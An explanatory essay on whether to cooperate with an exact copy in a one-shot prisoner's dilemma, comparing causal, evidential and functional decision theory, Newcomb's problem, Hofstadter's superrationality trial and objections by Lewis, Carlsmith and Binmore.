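# Cooperating with an exact copy in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and whether bounded inductive agents explain it

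## Setting up the game and saying what counts as a copy

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied puzzles of this form in 1950 at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker named the game and gave it its story, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each one leniency for confessing. Staying silent counts as cooperating, and confessing counts as defecting.

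Suppose the two players are runs of the same computer program. They receive the same input, cannot communicate, and move only once. Each aims only to maximize its own payoff. In standard game theory, defecting is the rational move here, as it is against any other opponent. But if the program is deterministic, both runs must make the same move, so they either both defect or both cooperate, and each gets a higher payoff if both cooperate. The philosopher Robert Nozick described a similar dilemma between twins in 1969, and philosophers still disagree about whether the match between the players gives either of them a reason to cooperate.

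### The payoffs and the case for defecting

The table shows what the players earn. The first number in each cell goes to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| **Defect** | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

These payoffs arise if each player finds 1/3 on the table and can either take it (defect) or leave it (cooperate). If a player leaves it, the bank gives the other player 2/3. When both leave the money, each gets 2/3. When both take it, each gets 1/3. When only one takes it, that player gets 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 and the other gets nothing. So cooperating always costs a player 1/3 and gives the other player 2/3.

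Defecting earns 1 rather than 2/3 if the other player cooperates, and 1/3 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Because defecting earns 1/3 more in both cases, game theorists say that it *strictly dominates* cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that this argument for defecting requires each player to know only its own payoffs, not to assume that the other player is rational or guess what the other player will do.

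A second standard concept, the *Nash equilibrium*, gives the same answer. It is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to defection and go from 2/3 to 1. An outcome with one defector is not an equilibrium either, because the cooperator could switch and go from 0 to 1/3. That leaves mutual defection, which is an equilibrium because if one player switches to cooperation, its payoff drops from 1/3 to 0. Randomizing adds no further equilibrium, since a player who cooperates with any positive probability could gain by lowering that probability to zero.

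Mutual defection is still a poor result. The two players earn 2/3 in total, compared with 4/3 if both cooperate and 1 if only one does, so taking turns as the lone defector would also earn them less than joint cooperation. Flood and Dresher saw the game as a counterexample to the claim that a game's Nash equilibria are its natural solutions, which seems to be why they valued it.

### One round against many

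Self-interested players can end up cooperating if they play the game repeatedly. Suppose that each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects in every later round. A player who defects first gains 1/3 in that round (1 instead of 2/3) and loses 1/3 in every later round (1/3 instead of 2/3). If the game has the same chance of continuing after every round, and the players can expect at least one more round on average, defecting first does not increase a player's expected total. The players must also not know which round will be the last. If they knew, both would defect in that round, since no later round would be left in which to punish them. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

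None of this helps with a single game against a copy. The copy has no later round in which to punish defection or reward cooperation, and neither player sees the other's move before choosing its own. If cooperating is the right choice, the reason must be found in that single round.

The distinction between one-shot and repeated play is easy to lose when the players are learners, because they need many rounds to learn from. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) have two learners, called boundedly rational inductive agents, play the same game repeatedly. But each learner is *myopic*, meaning that it aims only at the current round's reward and ignores how its move might affect later rounds. The paper therefore describes its result, that such learners can come to cooperate, as unrelated to the "folk theorems" for repeated games, which concern the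 outcomes players can sustain by threats.

### What "copy" can mean

The word "copy" covers several kinds of opponent, and they differ in how likely the two moves are to match.

An **exact copy** is an opponent running the same deterministic program as the player on the same input. Their moves always match, so the two outcomes in the payoff table where only one player defects cannot occur. The players don't need to communicate for this to happen, just as two calculators don't need to communicate to get the same answer for 17 × 23.

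Two runs of the same program can make different moves if they don't receive the same input. Suppose one run receives the message that it is player 1 and the other that it is player 2. If the program defects as player 1 and cooperates as player 2, the two moves will never match, even though the code is identical. A clock reading or a memory of earlier games can have the same effect if it differs between the runs. An exact copy in the strict sense must therefore match the player in everything that could affect the move.

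A **copy with its own random numbers** runs the same program, but the program tosses a (possibly biased) coin and each run tosses separately. Both runs cooperate with the same probability *p*, but their moves can differ. The moves match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.82 for *p* = 0.9 and 0.5 for *p* = 1/2.

It is tempting to treat a high rate of matching as if it made one player's move a sign of the other's. It doesn't. Take *p* = 0.9 and suppose that the player knows this. The copy will cooperate with probability 0.9 if the player's own coin comes up "cooperate", and with probability 0.9 if it comes up "defect". The moves match most of the time only because both runs usually cooperate. A player's own move becomes informative when the player does not know *p*. If every value of *p* seems equally likely beforehand, the player should expect the copy to cooperate with probability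 1/2; after seeing itself cooperate, it should raise that to 2/3, because its own move is a small piece of evidence about the program that both of them run. (If the two runs draw on the same random numbers, those numbers are simply part of a shared input, and the opponent is an exact copy again.)

A **similar reasoner** might be another person with the same training or a different program built along the same lines. This description doesn't fix the probability that the two will decide alike, so the player has to estimate it for the situation at hand. General resemblance may be a poor guide, since two people can agree about nearly everything and still choose differently in a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments in which identical and fraternal twins cooperated with each other more often than strangers did, but says there is no suggestion that they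 did so because they reasoned about their likeness. The twins may just have been kinder to each other.

### Newcomb's problem and Lewis's argument

The dispute over copies is closely tied to Newcomb's problem, which goes back to the physicist William Newcomb. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, credit Nozick's 1969 essay with introducing it to philosophers. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1 million or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already guessed the player's choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if the guess was that the player would take that box alone.

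Two-boxers, who favour taking both boxes, argue that the million is already either there or not, so taking both brings $1,000 more in either case. This is the dominance argument again. One-boxers answer that people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with a million, while those who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. This resembles the reasoning that a program which cooperates with its exact copy earns 2/3, while one which defects earns 1/3.

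David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the resemblance is complete. He first retells the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's money. Each prisoner can take $1,000 from a transparent box. A prisoner who declines gets nothing for it, but the partner then receives a million. From either prisoner's point of view, three things hold:

1. I can take a thousand or leave it.
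2. I may also get a million, and nothing I do now has any effect on whether I get it.
3. I get the million if and only if you leave your thousand.

Newcomb's problem shares the first two points but replaces the third with the condition that I get the million if and only if someone predicts that I will leave my thousand. Lewis turns this condition, by small steps, into the one about the fellow prisoner.

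Lewis first argues that the prediction need not come before the choice, because what matters to both sides of the dispute is that the choice cannot influence the prediction. Nor does anybody have to make a prediction. It is enough that the million depends on the outcome of some process that *could* justify one, so a machine could do the whole job without anyone forming a belief about the player. The obvious process is a simulation, which puts a replica of the player in a replica of the player's situation to see what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or a pattern of beads on an abacus. Replicas also vary in accuracy, and the easiest one to find is another person in the same predicament, namely the fellow prisoner. The condition then becomes "I get the million if and only if you leave your thousand", which turns Newcomb's problem into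 a prisoner's dilemma. Lewis concludes that the dilemma consists of two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner.

Lewis argues that the final step does not require a good predictor, so it can hold even though a fellow prisoner is usually a much worse predictor than the one in Newcomb's story. The estimated reliability is the average of the player's confidence that the two will decide alike if the player takes the thousand and the player's confidence that they will decide alike if the player leaves it. The one-boxer's way of calculating favours leaving the thousand when this average exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the smaller prize divided by the larger. With prizes of a thousand and a million, the threshold is 0.5005, barely above the 0.5 of a coin toss.

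The threshold is higher in the game with payoffs of 2/3, 1/3, 1 and 0. The smaller prize, which a player can take, is 1/3, and the larger, which comes from the other player, is 2/3, so *r* is 1/2 and the threshold is 3/4. An exact copy exceeds it, with an average of 1. A copy with its own random numbers and a known *p* never does, because the average is 1/2 for every value of *p*. For *p* = 0.9, for example, the two confidences are 0.9 after cooperating and 0.1 after defecting. If the player starts out thinking every *p* equally likely, the average is 2/3, which is still too low. Whether a similar reasoner reaches 3/4 depends on the player's estimate. Below the threshold, both ways of reasoning recommend defection.

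Lewis was a two-boxer. He held that it is rational to defect however alike the two prisoners are, and however certain they are of deciding alike, because each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. His view that the two puzzles are the same therefore does not favour cooperation, but it does mean that anyone who would take only the opaque box and yet defect against an exact copy has to identify a relevant difference between the cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez among those who hold that the puzzles differ in significant ways.

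*Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2022) accepts Lewis's identification of the two problems and uses game theory to argue that one-boxing is correct if the problem recurs indefinitely and two-boxing is correct if it occurs only once. This may well explain why both answers feel natural. But it is a weak argument for defecting against an exact copy, because it assumes, from game theory, that defection is correct in a single game, which is the point in dispute when the other player is an exact copy.

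Unlike the dominance argument, the one-boxers' calculation requires the probability that the other player will cooperate given each of the player's own moves. Oesterheld and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, the literature contains no formal account of how to assign such conditional probabilities in Newcomb-like problems. A learning theory would have to fill that gap by explaining how an agent with limited computing power can use the rewards it has received to form expectations about what each move will bring, and when it can rely on those expectations.

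## Working out the choice under each decision theory

Causal, evidential and functional decision theorists agree that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected payoff, but they disagree about what the agent should expect from each act. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe an agent that builds a hypothetical model of the world for each possible act, calculates the expected payoff in each model, and takes the act with the highest. On their account, the three theories differ only in how the agent represents the world and how it builds these models.

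Against a copy, the calculation takes four steps:

1. List the acts. Here they are cooperating and defecting.
2. Settle what stays the same when the agent imagines switching from one act to the other. This is where the theories disagree.
3. Assign two probabilities: *a*, that the copy cooperates if the agent cooperates, and *b*, that the copy cooperates if the agent defects.
4. Weight the payoffs by these probabilities and compare.

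Cooperating earns 2/3 if the copy cooperates and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 2*a*/3. Defecting earns 1 if the copy cooperates and 1/3 otherwise, so it is worth 1/3 + 2*b*/3. Cooperating is therefore better when *a* exceeds *b* by more than 1/2. Whatever the copy does, the agent earns 1/3 less by cooperating than by defecting. The copy's cooperation adds 2/3 to the agent's payoff, so its probability must be more than 1/2 higher when the agent cooperates to make up for this loss.

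How to work out *a* and *b* depends on what "if" means in step 3. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* illustrates two meanings with the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is true because we know somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a much bolder claim about how a different history would have gone. Evidential decision theorists read "if I cooperate" in the first sense, as information to learn from. Causal and functional decision theorists read it in the second sense, as a change to the world, but disagree about what else changes with the act.

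### Causal decision theory

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) holds fixed everything that its act does not cause. Its move has no effect on the copy's move, so *a* and *b* are the same number. Call it *q*, the probability that the copy cooperates. Then

- cooperating is worth 2*q*/3,
- defecting is worth 1/3 + 2*q*/3,

and defecting wins by 1/3 for every value of *q*. This is the dominance argument with probabilities added.

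A CDT agent may know that its opponent is a copy, but that knowledge does not affect its calculation. A graph with arrows from causes to effects, a method due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, shows why. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw the dilemma between twins with the source code at the top. Arrows run from the code to each player's policy (its rule for choosing) and from each policy to that player's move. To evaluate cooperating, a CDT agent sets its own move directly to "cooperate", which Pearl writes as *do*(cooperate). This cuts the arrow from its policy to its move, so the move carries no information about the code, and therefore none about the copy.

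MacDermott and colleagues also describe an experiment that could supply the numbers a CDT agent needs. The experimenter takes agents like the CDT agent, assigns their acts at random, and records what they earn. Suppose we did this with many programs, each paired with its own copy. In every pair, we would overwrite one run's move with the result of a coin toss and leave the other run alone. The runs forced to defect would earn 1/3 more on average than the runs forced to cooperate. If we overwrote nothing, every cooperator would earn 2/3 and every defector 1/3. Both results would be correct, and the dispute is over which of them should guide a player who is about to make a move that nobody will overwrite.

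A CDT agent can also misjudge how much it will earn. Suppose it starts out with no idea what the copy will do and sets *q* at 1/2. It expects 2/3 from defecting and does so, but the copy defects too, and each receives 1/3. Arbital describes a similar gap in a story about a parasite that makes people fond of cats. A CDT agent deciding whether to pet a cat expects $91 from petting it, but people who pet cats are more likely to have the parasite and average only $81. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent can correct its forecast by noticing that it is about to defect and lowering *q* to 0. Defecting is then worth 1/3 and cooperating nothing, so the agent still defects.

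### Evidential decision theory

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates each act by what it would expect if it learned that it had performed that act. Here *a* is the ordinary conditional probability P(copy cooperates | I cooperate), and *b* is P(copy cooperates | I defect). With an exact copy, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Cooperating is then worth 2/3 and defecting 1/3, so the agent cooperates.

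For a less exact copy, suppose the moves match with probability *s* whichever move the agent makes. Then *a* = *s* and *b* = 1 − *s*, so cooperating is worth 2*s*/3 and defecting is worth 1 − 2*s*/3. Cooperating is worth more when *s* is above 3/4.

| Probability *s* that the moves match | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
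| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Lewis's formula gives the figure of 3/4 for this game, since his average of the two confidences is above 3/4 exactly when *a* − *b* is above 1/2. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a primer for readers trained in standard game theory, gives the same 75 percent for prison terms of 0, 1, 2 and 3 years, which are evenly spaced like the payoffs 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. How similar two players must be before an EDT agent will cooperate depends on the payoffs.

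An EDT agent's choice depends only on the difference between the two conditional probabilities, even when they don't sum to 1. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability 0.95 if the agent does and 0.6 if it doesn't. The opponent will probably cooperate either way, and the agent defects because defecting is worth 0.73 and cooperating 0.63. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.05 instead, the agent cooperates because cooperating is worth 0.40 and defecting 0.37, even though cooperating carries a 40 percent chance of getting nothing.

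To estimate these probabilities, an agent could watch similar agents in the same situation and note what they did and earned. MacDermott and colleagues consider this easier than the experiment a CDT agent would need, because nobody has to intervene. But an agent that is already certain it will defect gives cooperating a probability of zero, and a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is ordinarily undefined. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for EDT, the agent ignores such an act and so does whatever it was certain it would do, good or bad. An agent that faces an exact copy and can work out its own program's output is in this position.

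### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce functional decision theory (FDT) with a dilemma between psychological twins. The twins sit in separate rooms, and each knows that the other reasons in the same way from the same considerations. As in Lewis's version, each twin receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect.

An FDT agent notes that she and her twin are following the same reasoning, and she considers how it should end. If it ends in cooperation, both twins cooperate and she gets the million. If it ends in defection, both defect and she gets a thousand. She prefers the million, so she cooperates. In the game with payoffs of 2/3 and 1/3, the same steps give *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so cooperating yields 2/3 and defecting yields 1/3.

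On this view, her choice is the output of a procedure, and anyone who runs the procedure gets the same output. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare this to two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. It would be odd to imagine one of them correctly giving a different sum while the other still gave 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. Cause and effect is a special case of this dependence, but a mere statistical pattern is not. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

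FDT's formal rule is close to CDT's. Both use Pearl's *do* operator, but a CDT agent applies it to a variable for its physical move, while an FDT agent applies it to a variable for the output of its decision function. The FDT agent then lets the change spread to everything that depends on that output, including the copy's move. MacDermott and colleagues explain the contrast in terms of compiling code, the step that turns the source into a working program. Altering the compiled result for one player would change only that player's move, whereas changing how the source compiles everywhere would change both players' moves.

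Unlike the CDT calculation, the FDT calculation requires the agent to imagine a logical contradiction, such as a program outputting "cooperate" on an input for which it logically must output "defect". The agent also needs to know beforehand which things in the world depend on its output. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that it has a graph containing this information, and they call learning the graph from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. With an exact copy, the description of the game provides the information, because it specifies that both players run the same program.

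The choice is harder to work out when the opponent is only partly similar. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) models two agents whose decisions are 80 percent correlated by letting the opponent's move follow the agent's output with probability 0.8 and be the opposite with probability 0.2. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is then worth 0.53 and defecting 0.47. At 70 percent, cooperating is worth 0.47 and defecting 0.53. An FDT agent has the same 3/4 threshold as an EDT agent, provided that the correlation between the agents' moves comes from their decision procedures. Against an opponent who uses a different procedure, such as a CDT agent, the FDT agent defects.

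### From timeless and updateless decision theory

FDT grew out of proposals that circulated informally for years. Yudkowsky had developed one called timeless decision theory, in which an agent also chooses as if settling the output of its own computation. In August 2009 Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on the discussion site LessWrong, saying there seemed little hope that Yudkowsky would publish his theory soon. Dai asked readers to imagine being a decision algorithm with access to its own source code, *S*, and to a string, *X*, that holds all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm has to choose an output string, *Y*. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, the post described updateless decision theory, though it didn't use that name, which came later.

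A timeless agent picks the best output given what it now knows. An updateless agent, in the theory's later form, picks a complete rule that assigns an output to every input it might have received. It rates each rule without considering the input it actually received, then gives the output that the best rule assigns to that input. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Yudkowsky's and Dai's work as forerunners of FDT. They say they prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses among rules, though they present the simpler version, in which it chooses among single acts.

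Against an exact copy with the same input, choosing a whole rule instead of a single action makes no difference. MacDermott and colleagues include updatelessness in their definition of FDT, but they attribute the theory's cooperation between twins to its logical notion of cause and effect. Updatelessness matters when the inputs differ. Suppose again that one run receives the message "you are player 1" and the other "you are player 2", and that the program is equally likely to be in either role. Cooperating in both roles earns 2/3, cooperating in only one earns 1/2 on average, and defecting in both earns 1/3. An agent that compares whole rules therefore cooperates whichever message it gets. An agent that considers only its output as player 1, and treats its output as player 2 as fixed, gains 1/3 by defecting.

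### Where evidential and functional decision theory part

EDT and FDT agents both cooperate with an exact copy, after comparing the payoff from mutual cooperation with the payoff from mutual defection. The EDT agent does so because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate, while the FDT agent does so because it is choosing the output of the procedure that also produces the copy's move.

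EDT and FDT differ when two events are correlated and neither depends on the agent's procedure. The standard example is the smoking lesion, which assumes that smoking is harmless. Some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking, and 99 percent of them develop lung cancer, compared with 1 percent of people without the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion neither runs nor predicts its decision procedure, so the procedure's output doesn't affect whether the lesion is present. A CDT agent also smokes.

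The same disagreement can arise in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players use quite different decision procedures, and their moves match 90 percent of the time only because a similar upbringing has biased both in the same direction. If neither knows whether the bias is towards cooperating or defecting, an EDT agent treats its own move as evidence of the direction. It cooperates because it expects a payoff of 0.6 from cooperating and 0.4 from defecting. An FDT agent defects because the players share no procedure through which its output could determine the other player's move.

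Even Yudkowsky and Soares doubt how much the smoking lesion should count against EDT. They call the problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it. In a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so the correlation that is supposed to worry the agent would not exist. They put more weight on a blackmail case, where they argue that EDT cannot be defended in this way. Their broader defence of FDT is that its followers end up better off, but critics reject this standard. *On Functional Decision Theory* grants that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem mostly leave richer, but still maintains that taking both is the rational choice.

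### Copies with their own random numbers

Now suppose that the program may randomize and that each run draws its own random numbers. Both runs cooperate with probability *p*. Each player gives up 1/3 with probability *p* and receives 2/3 from the other with probability *p*, so each expects

1/3 − *p*/3 + 2*p*/3 = 1/3 + *p*/3.

If each run cooperates with probability *p*, its expected payoff rises steadily from 1/3 at *p* = 0 to 2/3 at *p* = 1. A programmer who has to set one value of *p* for both runs should therefore make them cooperate for certain.

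A CDT agent that chooses its own *p* gets a different answer, because it holds the copy's probability fixed at some value *q*. It expects 1/3 − *p*/3 + 2*q*/3, which is highest when *p* is 0. (A training process that adjusted one player's *p* while holding the other's fixed would push it in the same direction.)

An EDT agent's choice depends on what it thinks it is choosing. Suppose first that it is certain of its own *p*, say 0.9, and thinks it is choosing a single move. Its move then gives it no evidence about the copy's move, as in the earlier example, so *a* and *b* are both 0.9. Cooperating is worth 0.6 and defecting 0.93, so the agent defects, as a CDT agent would. But if it always defected, its *p* would be 0, and it would have been wrong to be certain that *p* was 0.9.

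The agent that initially considers every *p* equally likely also defects, because with *a* at 2/3 and *b* at 1/3, defecting is worth 0.56 and cooperating is worth 0.44.

Suppose instead that the agent chooses *p* itself, by a deterministic calculation that the copy also carries out. Choosing any value of *p* is then conclusive evidence that the copy has chosen the same value. The EDT agent therefore chooses *p* = 1, which maximizes 1/3 + *p*/3. The random numbers are used only after this choice, and at *p* = 1 they have no effect.

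Lewis remarks in a note that if both prisoners are apt to choose at random, defecting is rational on any conception of rationality. That holds for CDT and for an EDT agent weighing a single move, but not for FDT, which nobody had yet proposed. MacDermott and colleagues suggest treating a randomizing agent as one that observes a random number before it decides. Its rule then assigns a move to each number, and both copies follow the same rule even though they see different numbers. An FDT agent chooses the rule, and the best rule is to cooperate whatever the number.

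### Superrationality and Hofstadter's letter

The argument for cooperating with someone who reasons as you do is older than FDT. Anatol Rapoport made it in 1966, and Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, treated both prisoners as predictable, like the player in Newcomb's problem. The best-known version is by the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter, who argued for it and tried it out on his friends in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985).

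Hofstadter's argument starts from arithmetic. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who each divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, without any contact. If reasoning alone settles what to do in a prisoner's dilemma, then all rational players will likewise reach the same answer, so they will either all cooperate or all defect. Each of them is better off if they all cooperate, so reasoning must lead them to cooperate. Hofstadter called players *superrational* if they take into account that the others are superrational too.

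He denied that this involves any magical influence over the other players. If their answers to the division problem were already on your desk in sealed envelopes, and you first worked out 49, then found your mistake and changed it to 39, you would expect the envelopes to contain 39 as well. Your estimate of what the others wrote would have changed, but the writing would not. He thought that a player should cooperate for the same reason even when everyone else has already moved. He also found that randomizing doesn't help. In a game where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the lone cooperator gets 0, two players who each cooperate with probability *p* can each expect 1 + 3*p* − *p*². This too is highest at *p* = 1.

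According to LessWrong, Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality and worked from particular examples. His text fits more than one of the later theories. The envelopes suggest EDT, since the player's conclusion is evidence of what the others have concluded. His appeal to a single course of reasoning that must reach the same result everywhere closely resembles the speech that Yudkowsky and Soares give their FDT agent.

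For the trial, Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each for a single letter, C or D, which would count as that person's move against each of the other nineteen. For each pairing, *Scientific American* would pay both players $3 if they both cooperated and $1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. If all twenty cooperated, each would get $57. If all defected, each would get $19. A lone defector would get $95 and leave the others with $54 each. Hofstadter told his friends to get as much money as they could, without caring whether they beat anyone, and not to consult each other.

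Fourteen defected and six cooperated. The defectors received $43 each and the cooperators $15.

Hofstadter had expected most of them to cooperate. Sidney Nagel defected, reasoning as a CDT agent would that his choice could not affect the others', so he might as well treat theirs as fixed. Robert Axelrod, known for his work on cooperation in repeated games, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Some of the cooperators had reasons that are not part of Hofstadter's argument. Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about gaining $3 by cooperating than $10 by defecting, Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin.

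Scott Buresh came closest to the argument. He assumed that everyone went through the same mental process as he did, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and forecast, fairly accurately, that about a third of the group would cooperate. He then held that forecast fixed, calculated that defecting would pay more, and defected. An agent that is certain of its own *p* and considers only its next move reasons the same way. Hofstadter objected that any such calculation favours defecting, whatever the forecast, because it leaves out the possibility that the others are making the same calculation.

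The trial was a weak test of what superrational players would do. In his letter, Hofstadter described the recipients as very bright, and about equally so, but did not say that they would all decide by reasoning alone. He later wished he had included a paragraph saying so. The trial does show how risky it is to assume that clever people will reason alike. With these payoffs, a player whose choice is mirrored by *m* of the other nineteen, while the rest defect, gets 3*m* dollars by cooperating and $19 by defecting. Cooperating earns more only if *m* is at least 7. Each of the six cooperators was mirrored by at most five others, so even if all six had reasoned identically, each would have earned $15 by cooperating and $19 if they had all defected.

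## Testing the argument for cooperation against its objections

The argument for cooperating with an exact copy can be written out in six steps:

1. My opponent runs the same deterministic program as I do, on the same input.
2. So whatever I do, my opponent does too.
3. So I can only choose between both of us cooperating and both of us defecting.
4. I earn 2/3 if we both cooperate and 1/3 if we both defect.
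5. I should choose the available outcome that earns me more.
6. So I should cooperate.

Steps 1 and 4 describe the game. Causal decision theorists accept step 2 as a forecast that the moves will match, but they reject step 3 because they hold that a player could still have made a different move from its copy. In *Game Theory* (2007), the economist Ken Binmore rejects step 2 for rational players in general, and he thinks that step 1 turns the prisoner's dilemma into some other game. Step 2 is also doubtful for EDT agents, who treat their own move as evidence of the copy's. If they already know which move they are inclined to make, they may learn nothing new from making it. FDT's defenders get from step 2 to step 3 by explaining how one choice can settle two moves, and critics question that explanation.

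### Whether the player could have done better

Suppose two copies have both cooperated and each has earned 2/3. A causal decision theorist will point out that the player's move had no effect on the copy's, so the player would have earned 1 by defecting. A friend who could see the copy's move and wanted the player to earn as much as possible would advise defecting whichever move she saw, so the player can predict her advice without asking.

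In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard considers dominance a stronger argument for defecting than either the Nash equilibrium or the minimum payoff that defecting guarantees (1/3 in the game used here). All three arguments rely on outcomes in which the two moves differ.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a version of the game with software twins to argue that the mismatched outcomes should be left out. In his example, you are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, move it far away, and show both of you the same simulated room, with a whiteboard and markers. Each of you can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for yourself. You are too far apart for even light to carry news of one choice to the other in time.

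You can decide what appears on your twin's whiteboard by writing it on your own. If someone offered you ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, you would fail, because your twin would have the same ideas as you at the same moment. The same is true when you choose whether to cooperate. If you reason that you would do better by defecting while your twin cooperates, you are considering a situation that cannot arise.

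A deterministic program has only one output for a given input, so it is unclear what it means to say that the player "could" either cooperate or defect. If the authorities made the copy on Monday and the twins choose on Friday, Monday's program and Friday's input already determine what they will do. Carlsmith avoids the conclusion that the twins have no choice by accepting *compatibilism*, the view that people can choose freely even if earlier events determine what they choose. He infers that each twin has a kind of control over the other's move, and even over what Monday's program was always going to do. The twin's choice on Friday settles what that was without changing the past.

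Suppose the program cooperates. To evaluate defecting, the causal theorist and Carlsmith both have to imagine something that won't happen. The causal theorist imagines this run defecting while the copy cooperates, which no deterministic program can do against an exact copy. Carlsmith imagines both runs defecting. This program won't do that either, but many programs would, and a player that hasn't yet worked out its own output can't rule out being one of them. The player can rule out a mismatch before it begins to deliberate, which seems a good reason to leave the mismatched outcomes out of the choice.

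A causal theorist can reply that a mismatch is physically possible. A stray particle might flip one run's move at the last moment but not the other's, and the run that defected by accident would then earn 1. But the player cannot decide to have such an accident, because its copy makes the same decision. The causal theorist is right about what defecting would cause. The remaining disagreement is over whether a player should base its choice on effects it could benefit from only through a malfunction.

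Carlsmith also objects that what a CDT agent expects differs from what it gets. An agent that is 99 percent sure its twin will defect expects $10,000 from cooperating, but whenever it cooperates, its twin does too, and it gets $1 million. A causal theorist can answer that only the difference in value between the two acts matters, and that defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever the agent expects its twin to do.

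Some people have tried to justify one-boxing in causal terms. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem works by simulating the player perfectly, the player cannot tell whether it is the real player or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box. Suppose the player considers both possibilities equally likely, cares only about the real player's winnings, and is 99 percent confident that both versions will take one box. One-boxing is then worth $995,005 and two-boxing $495,505, even to a CDT agent. This argument does not work for selfish copies in a prisoner's dilemma, because whichever copy the player is, cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1/3 and benefits only the other.

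The whiteboard argument is weaker when you and your twin receive different inputs. If you merely wear hats of different colours, you will probably still choose alike. But if you see a light signalling that your twin has already chosen, and your twin sees no such light, you might think your twin's choice is now beyond your control and defect for that reason. You would then have to estimate how likely your twin is to choose as you do, as you would with anyone who reasons similarly to you.

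### Binmore's fallacy of the twins

Binmore rejects, as the "fallacy of the twins", an argument like Hofstadter's about rational players in general: if Alice and Bob are both rational, they will choose alike, so each should cooperate. In a review of Robert Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, he credits Rapoport with inventing it, under the name "Symmetry Fallacy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Davis's 1977 and 1985 papers for a sympathetic version of such an argument, and Binmore's 1994 book for a long rebuttal. The argument still has defenders, including Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*.

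Binmore objects that Alice cannot count on Bob to match whatever choice she makes. If defecting is rational, two rational players will both defect. But if Alice irrationally cooperated, Bob would still defect. Similarly, Hofstadter's two schoolchildren will both write 39, but if one deliberately writes 40, that is no reason to think the other has too. The players match because each finds the right answer, so they cannot use the fact that they will match to work out which answer is right.

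This is a strong objection to *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, which argues that if both players are rational, their decision-making processes must be replicas of each other. But exact copies make the same choice because they run the same program. If a mistake in Alice's program makes it cooperate, Bob's program contains the same mistake and cooperates too. Step 2 therefore holds for exact copies whether or not they are rational.

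Binmore's other objection, that players in a prisoner's dilemma choose independently, does apply to exact copies. If the players have to choose alike, he argues, there is only one player. He accepts the twins argument when Alice and Bob are genetically identical and the question is which genetically determined behaviour best promotes biological fitness, but he calls this a correct analysis of the wrong game. He thinks the game is also wrong when the players match only with high probability, because any correlation between their choices means they are not choosing independently. He adds that the players would still defect if they received related information before moving, because defecting earns more whatever they learn.

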